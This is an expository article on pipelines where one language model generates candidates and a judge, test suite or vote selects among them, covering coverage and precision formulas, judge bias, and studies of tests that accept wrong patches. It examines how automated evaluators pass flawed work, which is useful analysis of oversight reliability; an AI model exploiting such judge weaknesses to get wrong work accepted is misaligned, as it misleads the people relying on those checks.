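# Pipelines in which one language model generates candidates and another selects among them: how selection fails and how evaluators are fooled

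## How generator and selector pipelines work, and the argument for them

A language model asked the same question twice will often give two different answers, because it picks each word partly at random. Many AI systems use this variation. One model, the generator, produces several candidates (answers to a question, changes to a program, drafts of a report), and a second component, the selector, decides which candidate goes forward. A selector can be a suite of software tests, a count of votes, or a language model prompted to compare, score or approve candidates. A language model used this way is called a judge, and several judges whose verdicts the system combines are called a panel. One model can be both generator and judge. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had each model score its own candidates. Guan and Du (2026), in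 *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, used Gemini-3.1-Pro to generate and the older Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge.

Language models were first used as judges to evaluate other models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 and other strong models to rate chatbots on open-ended questions, because such questions have no answer key and human raters are slow and expensive. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, excluding ties, and two humans agreed on 81%. People read those results, but a pipeline can act on a judge's output without anyone having to read it. The output becomes "a decision that the pipeline executes", as *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) puts it. Such pipelines are now used in products and research. The code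 editor Cursor has picked a winner among parallel coding agents since December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) ranks biological hypotheses against one another, and the mathematics agent Aletheia, described in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), cycles between a generator, a verifier and a reviser.

### Coverage and the two acceptance rates

A pipeline of this kind succeeds only if at least one candidate is correct and the selector picks a correct one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) therefore calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probability that a correct candidate exists by the probability that the selector picks a correct one when one exists. The first probability is called coverage. If each of N candidates independently has the same probability p of being correct, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Benchmark tables often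 list coverage as pass@N.

Calling a candidate "correct" presupposes a ground truth, the reference standard against which a selector is measured. In a benchmark, this is an answer key or a set of tests that the model cannot see. In ordinary use there is usually no ground truth available, which is why the system needs a selector. A selector that accepts or rejects candidates has two rates: the true acceptance rate τ, the probability that it accepts a correct candidate, and the false acceptance rate f, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Neither rate means much alone. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a selector that rejects everything is worthless even though it never passes a wrong candidate, and that accepting everything is worse, despite never rejecting a correct candidate, because it also certifies broken work as done.

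Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones. So p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Coverage is 30% with one candidate, 83% with five and 97% with ten. Out of every 100 candidates, the judge on average does this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right candidates | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong candidates | 14 | 56 | 70 |
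| All candidates | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The judge gives the right verdict on 83% of candidates, but only about 66% of the candidates it accepts are correct. Generating more candidates cannot raise that precision.

### The main forms

In best-of-N, the generator draws N candidates and the system uses a selector, or judge, to choose one. If the judge only accepts or rejects, the system can pick at random among the accepted candidates; if it gives scores, the system takes the candidate with the highest score. Iyengar treats these rules separately because the result of taking the top score depends on how often the judge is right at the very top of its scale, which its average error rates don't determine. A judge's scores also vary from one call to the next, so a system may score each candidate several times and average the results. With 128 candidates, the pool size in the selection experiments of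 Buvanesh and colleagues, scoring each candidate alone three times takes 384 calls to the judge. Scoring them in random groups of four, the method they propose, takes 96.

A retry loop draws one candidate at a time and stops at the first that the selector accepts. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that rejecting a right candidate therefore only leads to another attempt, whereas accepting a wrong one makes it the output. The judge with the 90% and 20% rates accepts 41% of candidates, so its loop stops after two or three draws on average.

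Tournaments replace scores with comparisons, on the reasoning that it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one alone. Guan and Du run a knockout, in which eight candidates need seven matches. A judge sees each pair in both orders and may declare no preference; if the two readings conflict, the choice is made at random. Guan and Du have several judges vote on each match, each assessing a single aspect such as logical soundness. In one match, the problem was to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One candidate answered 8 because it forgot to count the rotations. The other multiplied 8 by the seven possible positions and got 56, the correct answer. Four of the five judges preferred the second candidate, and the fifth, which was checking units, had no preference.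 A judge who saw only the first solution could easily have missed its mistake.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no judge. The generator solves the problem several times, and the system returns the most common final answer. This requires answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work for essays, because each one is different.

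Finally, in repeated revision, the generator uses the judge's criticism to produce the next candidate. *Define outcomes*, Anthropic's documentation for a developer feature, describes a loop in which a separate grader reads an agent's work, lists the criteria it fails, and sends it back, for three rounds by default and at most twenty. An engineer at Anthropic reported in March 2026 on running such a loop for 5 to 15 rounds on website designs. Scores generally rose, though the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. Each candidate responds to the judge's complaints about the previous one, so the candidates are not independent draws and the simple coverage formula does not apply.

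### What a judge reads and what it returns

Under the standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues, the model must act as an impartial judge of two answers to a user's question. It must weigh their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and must not let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect the result. It first writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as a single letter in a fixed format: A, B, or C for a tie. In one variant, the model scores a single answer from 1 to 10. Another variant adds a reference solution for the judge to compare against.

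One of their examples shows the kind of thing that comes back. A customer buys five books at 20 dollars, three at 30 and two at 45. One assistant put the total at 115 dollars, the other at 295. GPT-4 listed the subtotals correctly, as 100, 90 and 90, added them up to 295, and gave its verdict to the second assistant. The ground truth is 280, and GPT-4 found it without trouble when asked the question on its own. A program that reads only the final letter would have passed on a wrong answer with a worked calculation attached. (This was a model of 2023, and the arithmetic would not trouble a current one.)

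Instructions in 2026 products tend to be narrower. The sample rubric in Anthropic's documentation is for a company valuation spreadsheet and requires revenue data from the last five fiscal years, a long-term growth rate no higher than that of the economy, and all figures in a single file. Anthropic advises developers to write checkable criteria like these because the grader scores each criterion separately and vague ones make its verdicts noisy. The result is a status and an explanation. The status shows whether the work is satisfactory, the work needs revision, the rounds have run out, or the rubric does not fit the task. Software acts on the status. The explanation goes to the generator, and a person may never read it.

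### Selecting and blending

A selector returns one of the candidates unchanged. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) define it as a function that maps a pool of candidates to the index of one member. For tasks where answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, they score a selector from 0 (no better than a random pick) to 1 (always picks the best candidate in the pool).

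Blending differs from selection in that a model reads several candidates and writes a new text from them. When Cursor announced its judge, several users replied that they would prefer blending, since one plan is seldom better than another in every respect. But a blended text can contain errors that no candidate had, and judgments of the candidates don't apply to it.

Maryanskyy and colleagues compared selecting among candidates with blending them on 42 tasks, using a team of different models and a single Claude Opus model as the baseline. Candidates that a judge selected had a win rate of 81% against the baseline. Blended answers had a win rate of 18%, and the panel preferred them to the baseline on none of the 42 tasks. These figures overstate selection's advantage because the evaluation was not fully independent of the judging it assessed. When fully independent judges repeated the evaluation,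 the win rates shrank by 53 to 67%, but the direction of every comparison stayed the same. Blending can work in other settings. *V1* (2026) reports a loop on competition mathematics that repeatedly blends candidates, guided by the model's own pairwise comparisons. It reached 93.3%, and did so sooner than blending alone.

### The argument

The case for letting a generator and a selector work by themselves rests on five premises.

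1. Among many candidates, at least one is probably good.
2. Checking a candidate is easier than producing one, so a model can recognise good work that it could not reliably write.
3. The selector's errors are not the generator's errors.
4. The selector is not swayed by who wrote a candidate or how it is presented.
5. Picking the top score does not seek out the selector's errors.

Therefore the output is better than a single attempt would have been, and people can use it without checking it.

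Premise 1 has the most direct evidence. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model of the time 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues. The share of issues with at least one working fix rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with all 250. Extra attempts also help stronger models. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, an agent benchmark, making five attempts instead of one raises coverage by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Fable 5.1. However, the gain is smaller than the coverage formula suggests, because tasks differ in difficulty. Iyengar examined a small model that succeeds on 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, its coverage after ten attempts would be 96%, but it is actually 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the problems, so extra attempts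 at those produce mostly wrong answers.

People usually support the claim that checking is easier with an analogy to proofs, which take less talent to follow than to find. Practical experience also supports the claim. The engineer at Anthropic found that tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical was "far more tractable than making a generator critical of its own work". This finding shows what prompts can achieve, but not how often the sceptical evaluator is right.

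Separation is also the standard way to secure premise 3. Anthropic's grader works in its own context window, so it sees the finished work without the reasoning that led to it and cannot be swayed by that reasoning. Two copies of one model still share their training, though, and the single false acceptance rate of 20% in the running example obscures this problem. It could mean that the judge accepts one wrong answer in five on every kind of task, or that it accepts every wrong answer on a fifth of the tasks and none on the rest. In the second case, a retry loop on any task in that fifth would accept the first wrong answer it received.

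The prompt of Zheng and colleagues addresses authorship and presentation by instructing the judge to ignore order, length and names. This shows which biases worried its designers, but it isn't evidence that the instruction works. The Anthropic engineer still found the separate evaluator "inclined to be generous towards LLM-generated outputs". Premise 5 is easier to overlook. If a judge overrates a few wrong candidates, a random pick will seldom land on one, but a search for the highest score gives each of them a chance to win, and a longer search finds more of them.

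The second half of the conclusion needs more support than the first. For the output to be better than a single attempt, τ roughly just has to exceed f, since accepted candidates are then right more often than candidates in general. For people to use the output unchecked, the remaining errors must also be rare enough and minor enough for the purpose. Providers differ in how much of this they claim. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents its revision loop as a way for agents to correct themselves "without a human needing to review each attempt", and mentions a writing service that returns only the drafts its grader passes. The same announcement reports gains of up to 10 points in task success over an ordinary prompting loop. Those gains support only the first half of the conclusion, because a system can gain ten points and still fail often. Google DeepMind claims less for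 Co-Scientist, whose final proposal goes to a scientist for review.

All five premises are strongest when the selector is not a judge. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, single out proof assistants such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A proof assistant does not share the generator's blind spots, and its verdict does not depend on writing style, so searching harder for a proof it will accept does not favor proofs that only look valid. Many systems that work on mathematics do not use a proof assistant. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), the agents Danus and Ansatz accept intermediate claims on the basis of a language model's review and build further arguments on them.

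## What a fallible selector does to the final output

The share of coverage that reaches the user depends on the selector's two acceptance rates and how often the generator is right. Iyengar derived the exact relation in a few lines of algebra.

### The success formula

In a retry loop working on one task, each candidate is right and accepted with probability a = τp, or wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Otherwise the judge rejects it and the loop draws another. The judge therefore accepts each candidate with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

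The loop succeeds on draw k if the judge rejects the first k − 1 candidates and then accepts a right one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Summing over N draws gives:

Success after N draws = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that the judge accepts a candidate within N draws, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are right, which does not depend on N. Success therefore rises towards a/s, the precision ceiling.

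The formula also covers a system that draws all N candidates at once and picks at random among the accepted ones. Iyengar proves this by assigning each candidate a random arrival time. Picking the first accepted candidate to arrive is then the same as picking one at random from those accepted, so the batch behaves like a retry loop.

In the earlier example, with τ = 0.9, f = 0.2 and p = 0.3, a is 0.27, s is 0.41 and the ceiling is 0.66. Now suppose the same pipeline meets a hard task, on which the generator is right only 5% of the time. Then a is 0.045, s is 0.235, and the ceiling drops to 0.19. Out of 100 tasks of each kind, the pipeline would on average produce the following:

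| Task | Draws | At least one right candidate | Right output | Wrong output | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 1 | 30 | 27 | 14 | 59 |
| p = 0.3 | 5 | 83 | 61 | 32 | 7 |
| p = 0.3 | 16 | 99.7 | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| p = 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 19 | 76.5 |
| p = 0.05 | 5 | 23 | 14 | 60 | 26 |
| p = 0.05 | 16 | 56 | 19 | 80 | 1 |

With sixteen draws, the pipeline returns an answer to almost every hard task, but about four in five of those answers are wrong. The success rate still rises, from 5% for a single unfiltered attempt to 19%. With only one draw, however, the judge would have accepted nothing on 76 or 77 of the 100 tasks, and the user would have known that those were unsolved. The extra draws mostly replace these missing answers with wrong ones.

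The ceiling is easier to calculate using odds. Among accepted candidates, the odds of right to wrong are the generator's own odds multiplied by τ/f. This judge multiplies the odds by 4.5, which turns 3 to 7 into 27 to 14, and 1 to 19 into 4.5 to 19. A judge good enough for ordinary tasks can therefore accept mostly wrong answers on hard ones. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, a judge with τ = 0.9 needs a false acceptance rate of about 2% when the generator is right 30% of the time, and 0.25%, or one in 400 wrong answers, when the generator is right 5% of the time.

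These figures rest on two assumptions. The first is that candidates for the same task are independent. Iyengar notes that duplicate and near-duplicate answers violate this, more so in large pools. The second, which matters much more, is that the judge's 20% false acceptance rate applies to every task. If all the false acceptances fall on a fifth of the tasks, the loop can safely continue on the others until it finds a right answer, so the average ceiling for the hard tasks is about 81%, not 19%. Reaching that ceiling takes far more draws, and success after sixteen is 43%. Iyengar found a similar pattern in CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, where the public tests accept no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. Calculating a ceiling therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed across tasks as well as their average rate.

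### How far selection falls short of coverage

In practice, the accuracy of selectors levels off well below coverage. Iyengar compared coverage with majority voting for the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, using 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage reached 98%, while majority voting stayed near 43%. When the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more samples make majority voting more likely to return that answer. Brown and colleagues had already found that selection by voting or by reward models (models trained to score answers) stops improving after several hundred samples.

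Judges can also accept many wrong answers. Iyengar took eight language-model judges from a 2025 data release and sent each candidate answer to one of them at random. On the mathematics set MATH-500, the judges accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so a judge's acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.8. The average ceiling over the tasks was about 72%.

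More recent agents have left a smaller gap. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the runs of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, where agents carry out tasks at a computer's command line. On 98.9% of tasks, at least one run succeeded. Their own system, which uses a model to select among runs, reached 86.5%, though the two figures may come from different pools. Part of the difficulty was that an ordinary judge gave both runs the same whole-number score in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues therefore averaged the 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. This raised the share of pairs in which the successful run outscored the failed one from 73.1% to 77.5%. Their judge in this test was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was far from the strongest model available in 2026.

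None of these comparisons changes the selector's error rate while holding everything else fixed, but Hou (2026) did so in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. A one-billion-parameter model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each, and a program with access to the correct answers selected from this fixed set of responses. The program's verdicts were perfect until Hou reversed a random share of them.

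| Selector | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None (a single sample) | 0.209 |
| Majority vote | 0.455 |
| Best of 32, perfect verdicts | 0.772 |
| Best of 32, 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 |
| Best of 32, 30% reversed | 0.287 |
| Best of 32, 50% reversed | 0.211 |
| Best of 32, checking only the answer's format | 0.213 |

A selector that was right nine times in ten lost 43% of what selection could have gained. The success formula accounts for most of this loss. If every question had been equally hard, with p = 0.209, the ceiling at τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would have been 0.70. The measured result was lower because the questions varied in difficulty. When the model answers a question correctly once in 32 attempts, a perfect checker always finds the right answer. A checker with 10% of its verdicts reversed also accepts about three of the 31 wrong answers, so the right one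 has only about a 27% chance of becoming the output.

Hou also trained the model with the same corrupted verdicts, and 10% noise did almost no damage. Two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from perfect verdicts. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, whereas selection uses the verdicts for one small pool, where a single false acceptance can decide the output. However, the errors in this experiment were random, while a judge's errors are usually systematic and do not average out.

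When there is only one candidate, an accept-or-reject selector can only reduce the number of correct outputs. Iyengar tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, using a language model to check patches written by an agent. A single attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues without the filter and 25.1% with it, because the filter rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses settings from a small sample of tasks with known answers, therefore used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This scoring treats a missing patch as no better than a wrong one, so a team that would rather have no patch than a broken one might still want the filter.

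### Why the answers that take longest to find are the least reliable

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) put the precision ceiling at the centre of the debate about repeated sampling two years before Iyengar's formula. The researchers had models write short programs for the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, used the benchmarks' original tests as the selector, and checked correctness with larger hidden test suites. In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted solution turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because their lists contained only whole numbers. Several weaker models produced so many wrong but accepted programs that, even with unlimited attempts, they could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o.

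In the same study, the share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts allowed, although each attempt was an independent draw and the tests never changed. Easy tasks get an accepted program in the first few attempts, so programs accepted later come mostly from hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

In the running example, suppose half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.05, and the pipeline stops each task at its first accepted answer. Then 49% of the answers the judge accepts on the first draw are right, compared with 37% on the fifth and 26% on the tenth. Precision on any single task is the same at every draw. Across a mix of tasks, though, a high number of attempts is a rough warning sign that the accepted answer may be wrong, and a pipeline can record that number without extra model calls.

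Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern when people checked the work. They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program accepted any solution whose final answer matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematicians with doctorates reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. The mathematicians rejected 28% of the solutions from problems that needed two attempts, 35% from those that needed three or four, and 49% from those that needed five to eight.

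Most of these solutions had the right final answer, so their faults were in the reasoning. In one example from a different model, the question concerned the decimal part of the square root of 2. The accepted solution broke down into strings of unrelated words before stating 2.414, which is correct to three decimal places. The number is still usable, but the derivation is useless to a reader or as training data for another model. Two language-model judges reviewed larger samples from the same groups and also found more faults where more attempts had been needed. But they found faults much less often than the mathematicians did. In the hardest group, one judge rejected 24.4% of solutions and the other 12.6%, compared with the mathematicians' 49%.

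The running example may even overstate how well judges do on hard tasks, because it keeps τ at 90%. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's answers to more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As problems became harder, the judges accepted fewer of the right answers, while their acceptance of wrong ones showed no clear trend. If τ falls to 60% on the task with p = 0.05, the ceiling falls from 19% to 14%. Iyengar's data on software patches suggest a partial offset, since the judge there was stricter on hard issues than on easy ones.

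Whether to keep drawing candidates also depends on how much harm a wrong output does. If a right output gains 1 and a wrong one loses c, accepting answers is worthwhile only when the odds of right to wrong exceed c. On the ordinary task, the judge in the running example accepts 27 right answers for every 14 wrong ones, so the pipeline loses value once an error loses more than about 1.9 times what a success gains. On the hard task the limit is about 0.24. Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real samples, treating computing as free. When an error lost four times what a success gained, making more than five attempts was not worthwhile for any of the four models they tested. When errors were harmful enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

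### Stronger generators and fixed tests

A better generator solves part of the problem, since a higher p raises the ceiling, but its errors are also harder to catch. Using the HumanEval samples of Stroebl and colleagues, Iyengar calculated how often the original tests accept a wrong program from each of 17 models. The rate rose almost in step with the models' ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues found that language-model judges also rejected fewer wrong answers when a stronger model had written them.

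This is compatible with the finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. Suppose the tests accept every right program, and take invented success rates of 10% for a weak model and 90% for a strong one. With false acceptance rates of 1.5% for the weak model and 31% for the strong one, wrong programs make up about 12% of the weak model's accepted work and 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's accepted work is more reliable, but the tests contribute less to that reliability. On a task that is hard even for the strong model, its higher false acceptance rate lowers the ceiling on accuracy.

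When the selector returns a score, adjusting the pass mark for each generator removes part of the effect. Iyengar examined 19 reward models that scored answers from a large Llama model and a small one. With a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. Iyengar then set a separate pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often under only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving the larger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike.

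Recalibrating the pass mark this way requires a sample of the new generator's answers labeled correct or incorrect, and the operator has to repeat the process whenever the generator changes. Tests that only pass or fail have no pass mark to adjust, so their owners can only write better tests.

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to decide whether a patch has resolved an issue, and audits show how much those tests could be improved. For every patch that passed, *SWE-Proof* (2026) had an automated auditor look for a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' own fix would pass. The auditor found one for 26.8% of the patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests by writing plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accept, then adding tests that reject them. About a fifth of the previously passing patches failed the new tests, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%,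 according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

A patch can fail a stricter test and still be correct, because the test may check for a detail of the developers' fix that the issue didn't specify. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that SWE-ABS had such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks until they were revised or removed before its main evaluation. The true share of wrong patches may therefore be lower than these audits suggest. An earlier study, reviewed in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), estimated that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, averaged over three older systems.

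Tests designed to catch wrong solutions, such as those for programming contests, can do much better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that only 4 of 216 accepted repairs to contest programs failed a fuller set of tests. Those repairs started from almost correct programs, which left less room for new errors. Still, the contrast with SWE-bench suggests that the probability that a passing solution is correct can range from about three in four to nearly one, depending on who wrote the tests and why.

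### When a diverse team of generators pays

A pipeline can draw candidates from several models instead of one, which makes the pool more varied but also adds weaker candidates. Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that the quality of the selector determines whether this tradeoff is worthwhile.

Maryanskyy and colleagues measure selector quality with a number s, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). This s is unrelated to the acceptance probability s in the success formula. If M is the average quality of a team's candidates and O is the average quality of the best candidate in each pool, the expected quality of the output is sO + (1 − s)M. This follows directly from how they define s, although they call it a modelling assumption. The actual assumption is that a selector's s stays the same from one team to another.

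They then compare the diverse team with copies of the best single model, whose average quality is μ. If copies give a selector nothing to choose from, their output has quality μ whatever the selector. The diverse team wins when s exceeds a threshold:

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the best model averages 7 out of 10, the diverse team averages 6.5, and the best candidate in each of the team's pools averages 7.5. The threshold s* is then 0.5, so the diverse team is worthwhile only if the selector gets more than halfway from random to perfect selection. Maryanskyy and colleagues estimated s* at 0.567, with a plausible range of 0.48 to 0.65, from a pilot study with eight tasks.

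The comparison of selecting with blending came from an experiment that tested five arrangements on tasks in areas such as coding, ethics, mathematics and creative writing. Each team produced three candidates. Three judges that had not generated any candidates (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3) selected the output by comparing candidates in pairs. In one arrangement the generators voted instead, and in another Claude Sonnet blended the candidates. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement on the baseline, which was a single call to Claude Opus.

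In the first three arrangements below, the original judges scored outputs they had selected themselves. The last column comes from the repeat with independent judges.

| Team | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges select | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges select | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |
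| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generators vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blend | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The reported shrinkage of 53 to 67% is in the gaps between arrangements, not in the win rates. The strong diverse team's lead over three copies of Opus fell from 0.298 to 0.111. The remaining lead is modest and is based on two judges. These figures exclude a third independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, which returned a tie in 99.6% of its comparisons. With it included, the strong diverse team's win rate is 0.500, but that number is hard to interpret because the calculation evidently doesn't count a tie as half a win, as the main analysis does. It gives the three copies of Opus a win rate of zero even though every verdict on them was a tie.

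The original judges also disagreed about how good the selected outputs were. The strong diverse team had a win rate of 0.958 when Claude Sonnet judged and 0.595 when DeepSeek did. The team with Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model, had the highest win rate. Maryanskyy and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the teams differed in both strength and mix of model families, so the result gives little reason to add weak models to a team on purpose.

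The assumption about copies is the most doubtful. The evidence for it is that all 756 of the independent judges' verdicts on the Opus team were ties. This could mean that the three answers were equally good, or that the judges could not tell them apart. DeepSeek, one of the original judges, did distinguish between them, with a win rate of 0.619 for the same team. All the answers also came from one setting of the parameter that controls how much a model's output varies.

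Where a ground truth exists, copies of one model plainly differ. The single small model in Hou's experiment was right on 21% of attempts, but at least one of its 32 samples was right for 77% of the questions. Kwok and colleagues describe two runs of Claude Opus 4.5 at making a slow database query faster. One run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other built a new database, never checked its query against the real one, and failed. A selector that could recognise such differences would have had a lot of room to improve on a random choice.

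Allowing for this raises the threshold. If H is the average quality of the best candidate among the copies, the diverse team wins only when s exceeds (μ − M) / ((O − M) − (H − μ)), provided that the denominator is positive. In the earlier example, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if the best of the copies averages 7.3. If it averages 7.5 or more, no selector can make the diverse team better. Maryanskyy and colleagues' threshold is therefore best read as a minimum. It probably understates the true threshold most on tasks with definite right answers, where one model's attempts vary most in quality.

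Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the diverse team with its own strongest member. If the judges simply preferred answers by GPT-5.4 or Gemini to answers by Opus, using that one model every time would also have beaten Opus. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using a good selector instead of a vote or a blend than for using a diverse team.

According to Iyengar, adding a second generator to a pipeline with a perfect selector helps only if the second model does better on the tasks that the first still fails after all its attempts, regardless of the models' average scores. Models from different developers often fail on the same tasks. On MATH, mixing Gemma-7B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have gained 5 points if their failures had been independent, but it gained 1.6. All 175 of the submitted systems that Iyengar examined failed to solve the same 26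 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

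## Is checking easier than producing, and when should a judge overrule a vote?

The success formula takes the judge's acceptance rates, τ and f, as given. Premise 2 is the reason to expect good rates. If checking is easier than producing, a judge can accept most right answers and few wrong ones, even on tasks the generator usually fails.

### Where checking is easier

In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the task is to find a setting of true-or-false variables that meets every condition on a list. Fifty variables have about a quadrillion possible settings, but checking one takes a single pass down the list. Checking a proof is also easier than producing one, because the checker never has to decide what to try next. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats producing a proof as searching for a chain of valid steps from premises to conclusion, and checking as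 following an existing chain.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, which is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. People who can't remember a name can often pick it out of a list. Similarly, a language model judging a statement only has to choose between "true" and "false", while a model writing an answer has to get a whole sequence of words right. The factual gap is less dependable than the computational one, because a model that never learned a fact can neither recall nor recognise it.

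Some evidence suggests that the advantage extends to proofs in ordinary language. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and their verdicts agreed with human annotators more often than their steps were correct. The models therefore did better than a judge that accepted every step, which would agree with the annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct. However, the comparison doesn't show what share of the wrong steps they caught.

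Tests can check code with little effort, though often incompletely. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models wrote programs, and the pipeline used a visible set of tests to determine when to stop trying. Failing these tests was much better evidence that a program was wrong than passing them was that it was right. None of the 95 programs that failed the visible tests was correct, but 25 of the 69 accepted programs from one model, and 11 of the 62 from the other, failed the final tests.

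*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks that are accurate, use few resources and are hard to exploit exist only where formal rules determine what is correct, as in proof checking, program execution and games. Even there, somebody has to state what counts as correct. A proof that a program meets its specification is little use if the specification is wrong, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that the quality of specifications written by models remains largely unexamined. More generally, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes applying a standard to a given answer, which is judging, from writing the standard, which is producing. Test suites written by models tend to reject correct solutions that differ from the expected one. A pipeline whose judge writes its own tests or rubric therefore loses part of the advantage it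 gets from checking being easier than producing.

### When checking means solving again

Many answers contain no evidence that they are correct, so a judge can check them only by solving the problem itself. To check a sum, it has to add the numbers again, and to check a bare historical date, it has to know the date or look it up.

Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in the judges' written reasoning. When judges rejected right answers, they had often made mistakes solving the problem themselves and then trusted their own wrong answer over the right one. This helps explain why τ falls on hard problems.

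If judging an answer partly requires solving the problem, good solvers should be good judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models in both roles. Each model compared its own answer with answers from seven others, and only pairs with exactly one right answer counted. The correlation between a model's accuracy as a solver and as a judge was 0.795 on competition mathematics, 0.708 on factual questions and 0.899 on short programs.

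Part of that correlation comes from the design. Every pair included the judge's own answer, and a stronger model's answer is more often right, so even a judge that always picked its own answer would score higher if it were better at solving. Chen and colleagues did find that judges often preferred their own wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues, whose judges assessed answers from many models, found that the relationship also depends on difficulty. It was roughly linear on problems of medium difficulty, but extra solving ability made little difference on easy ones.

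In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured a judge's benefit as the precision of the answers it accepts minus the generator's accuracy. In the running example this gain is 66 − 30 = 36 points. Across 37 models and nine tasks, gains were larger for mathematics and logic than for factual recall, as the computational argument predicts. They were smallest when a model judged its own answers. This may be because newer models already check their work as they write, leaving little for a second pass to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

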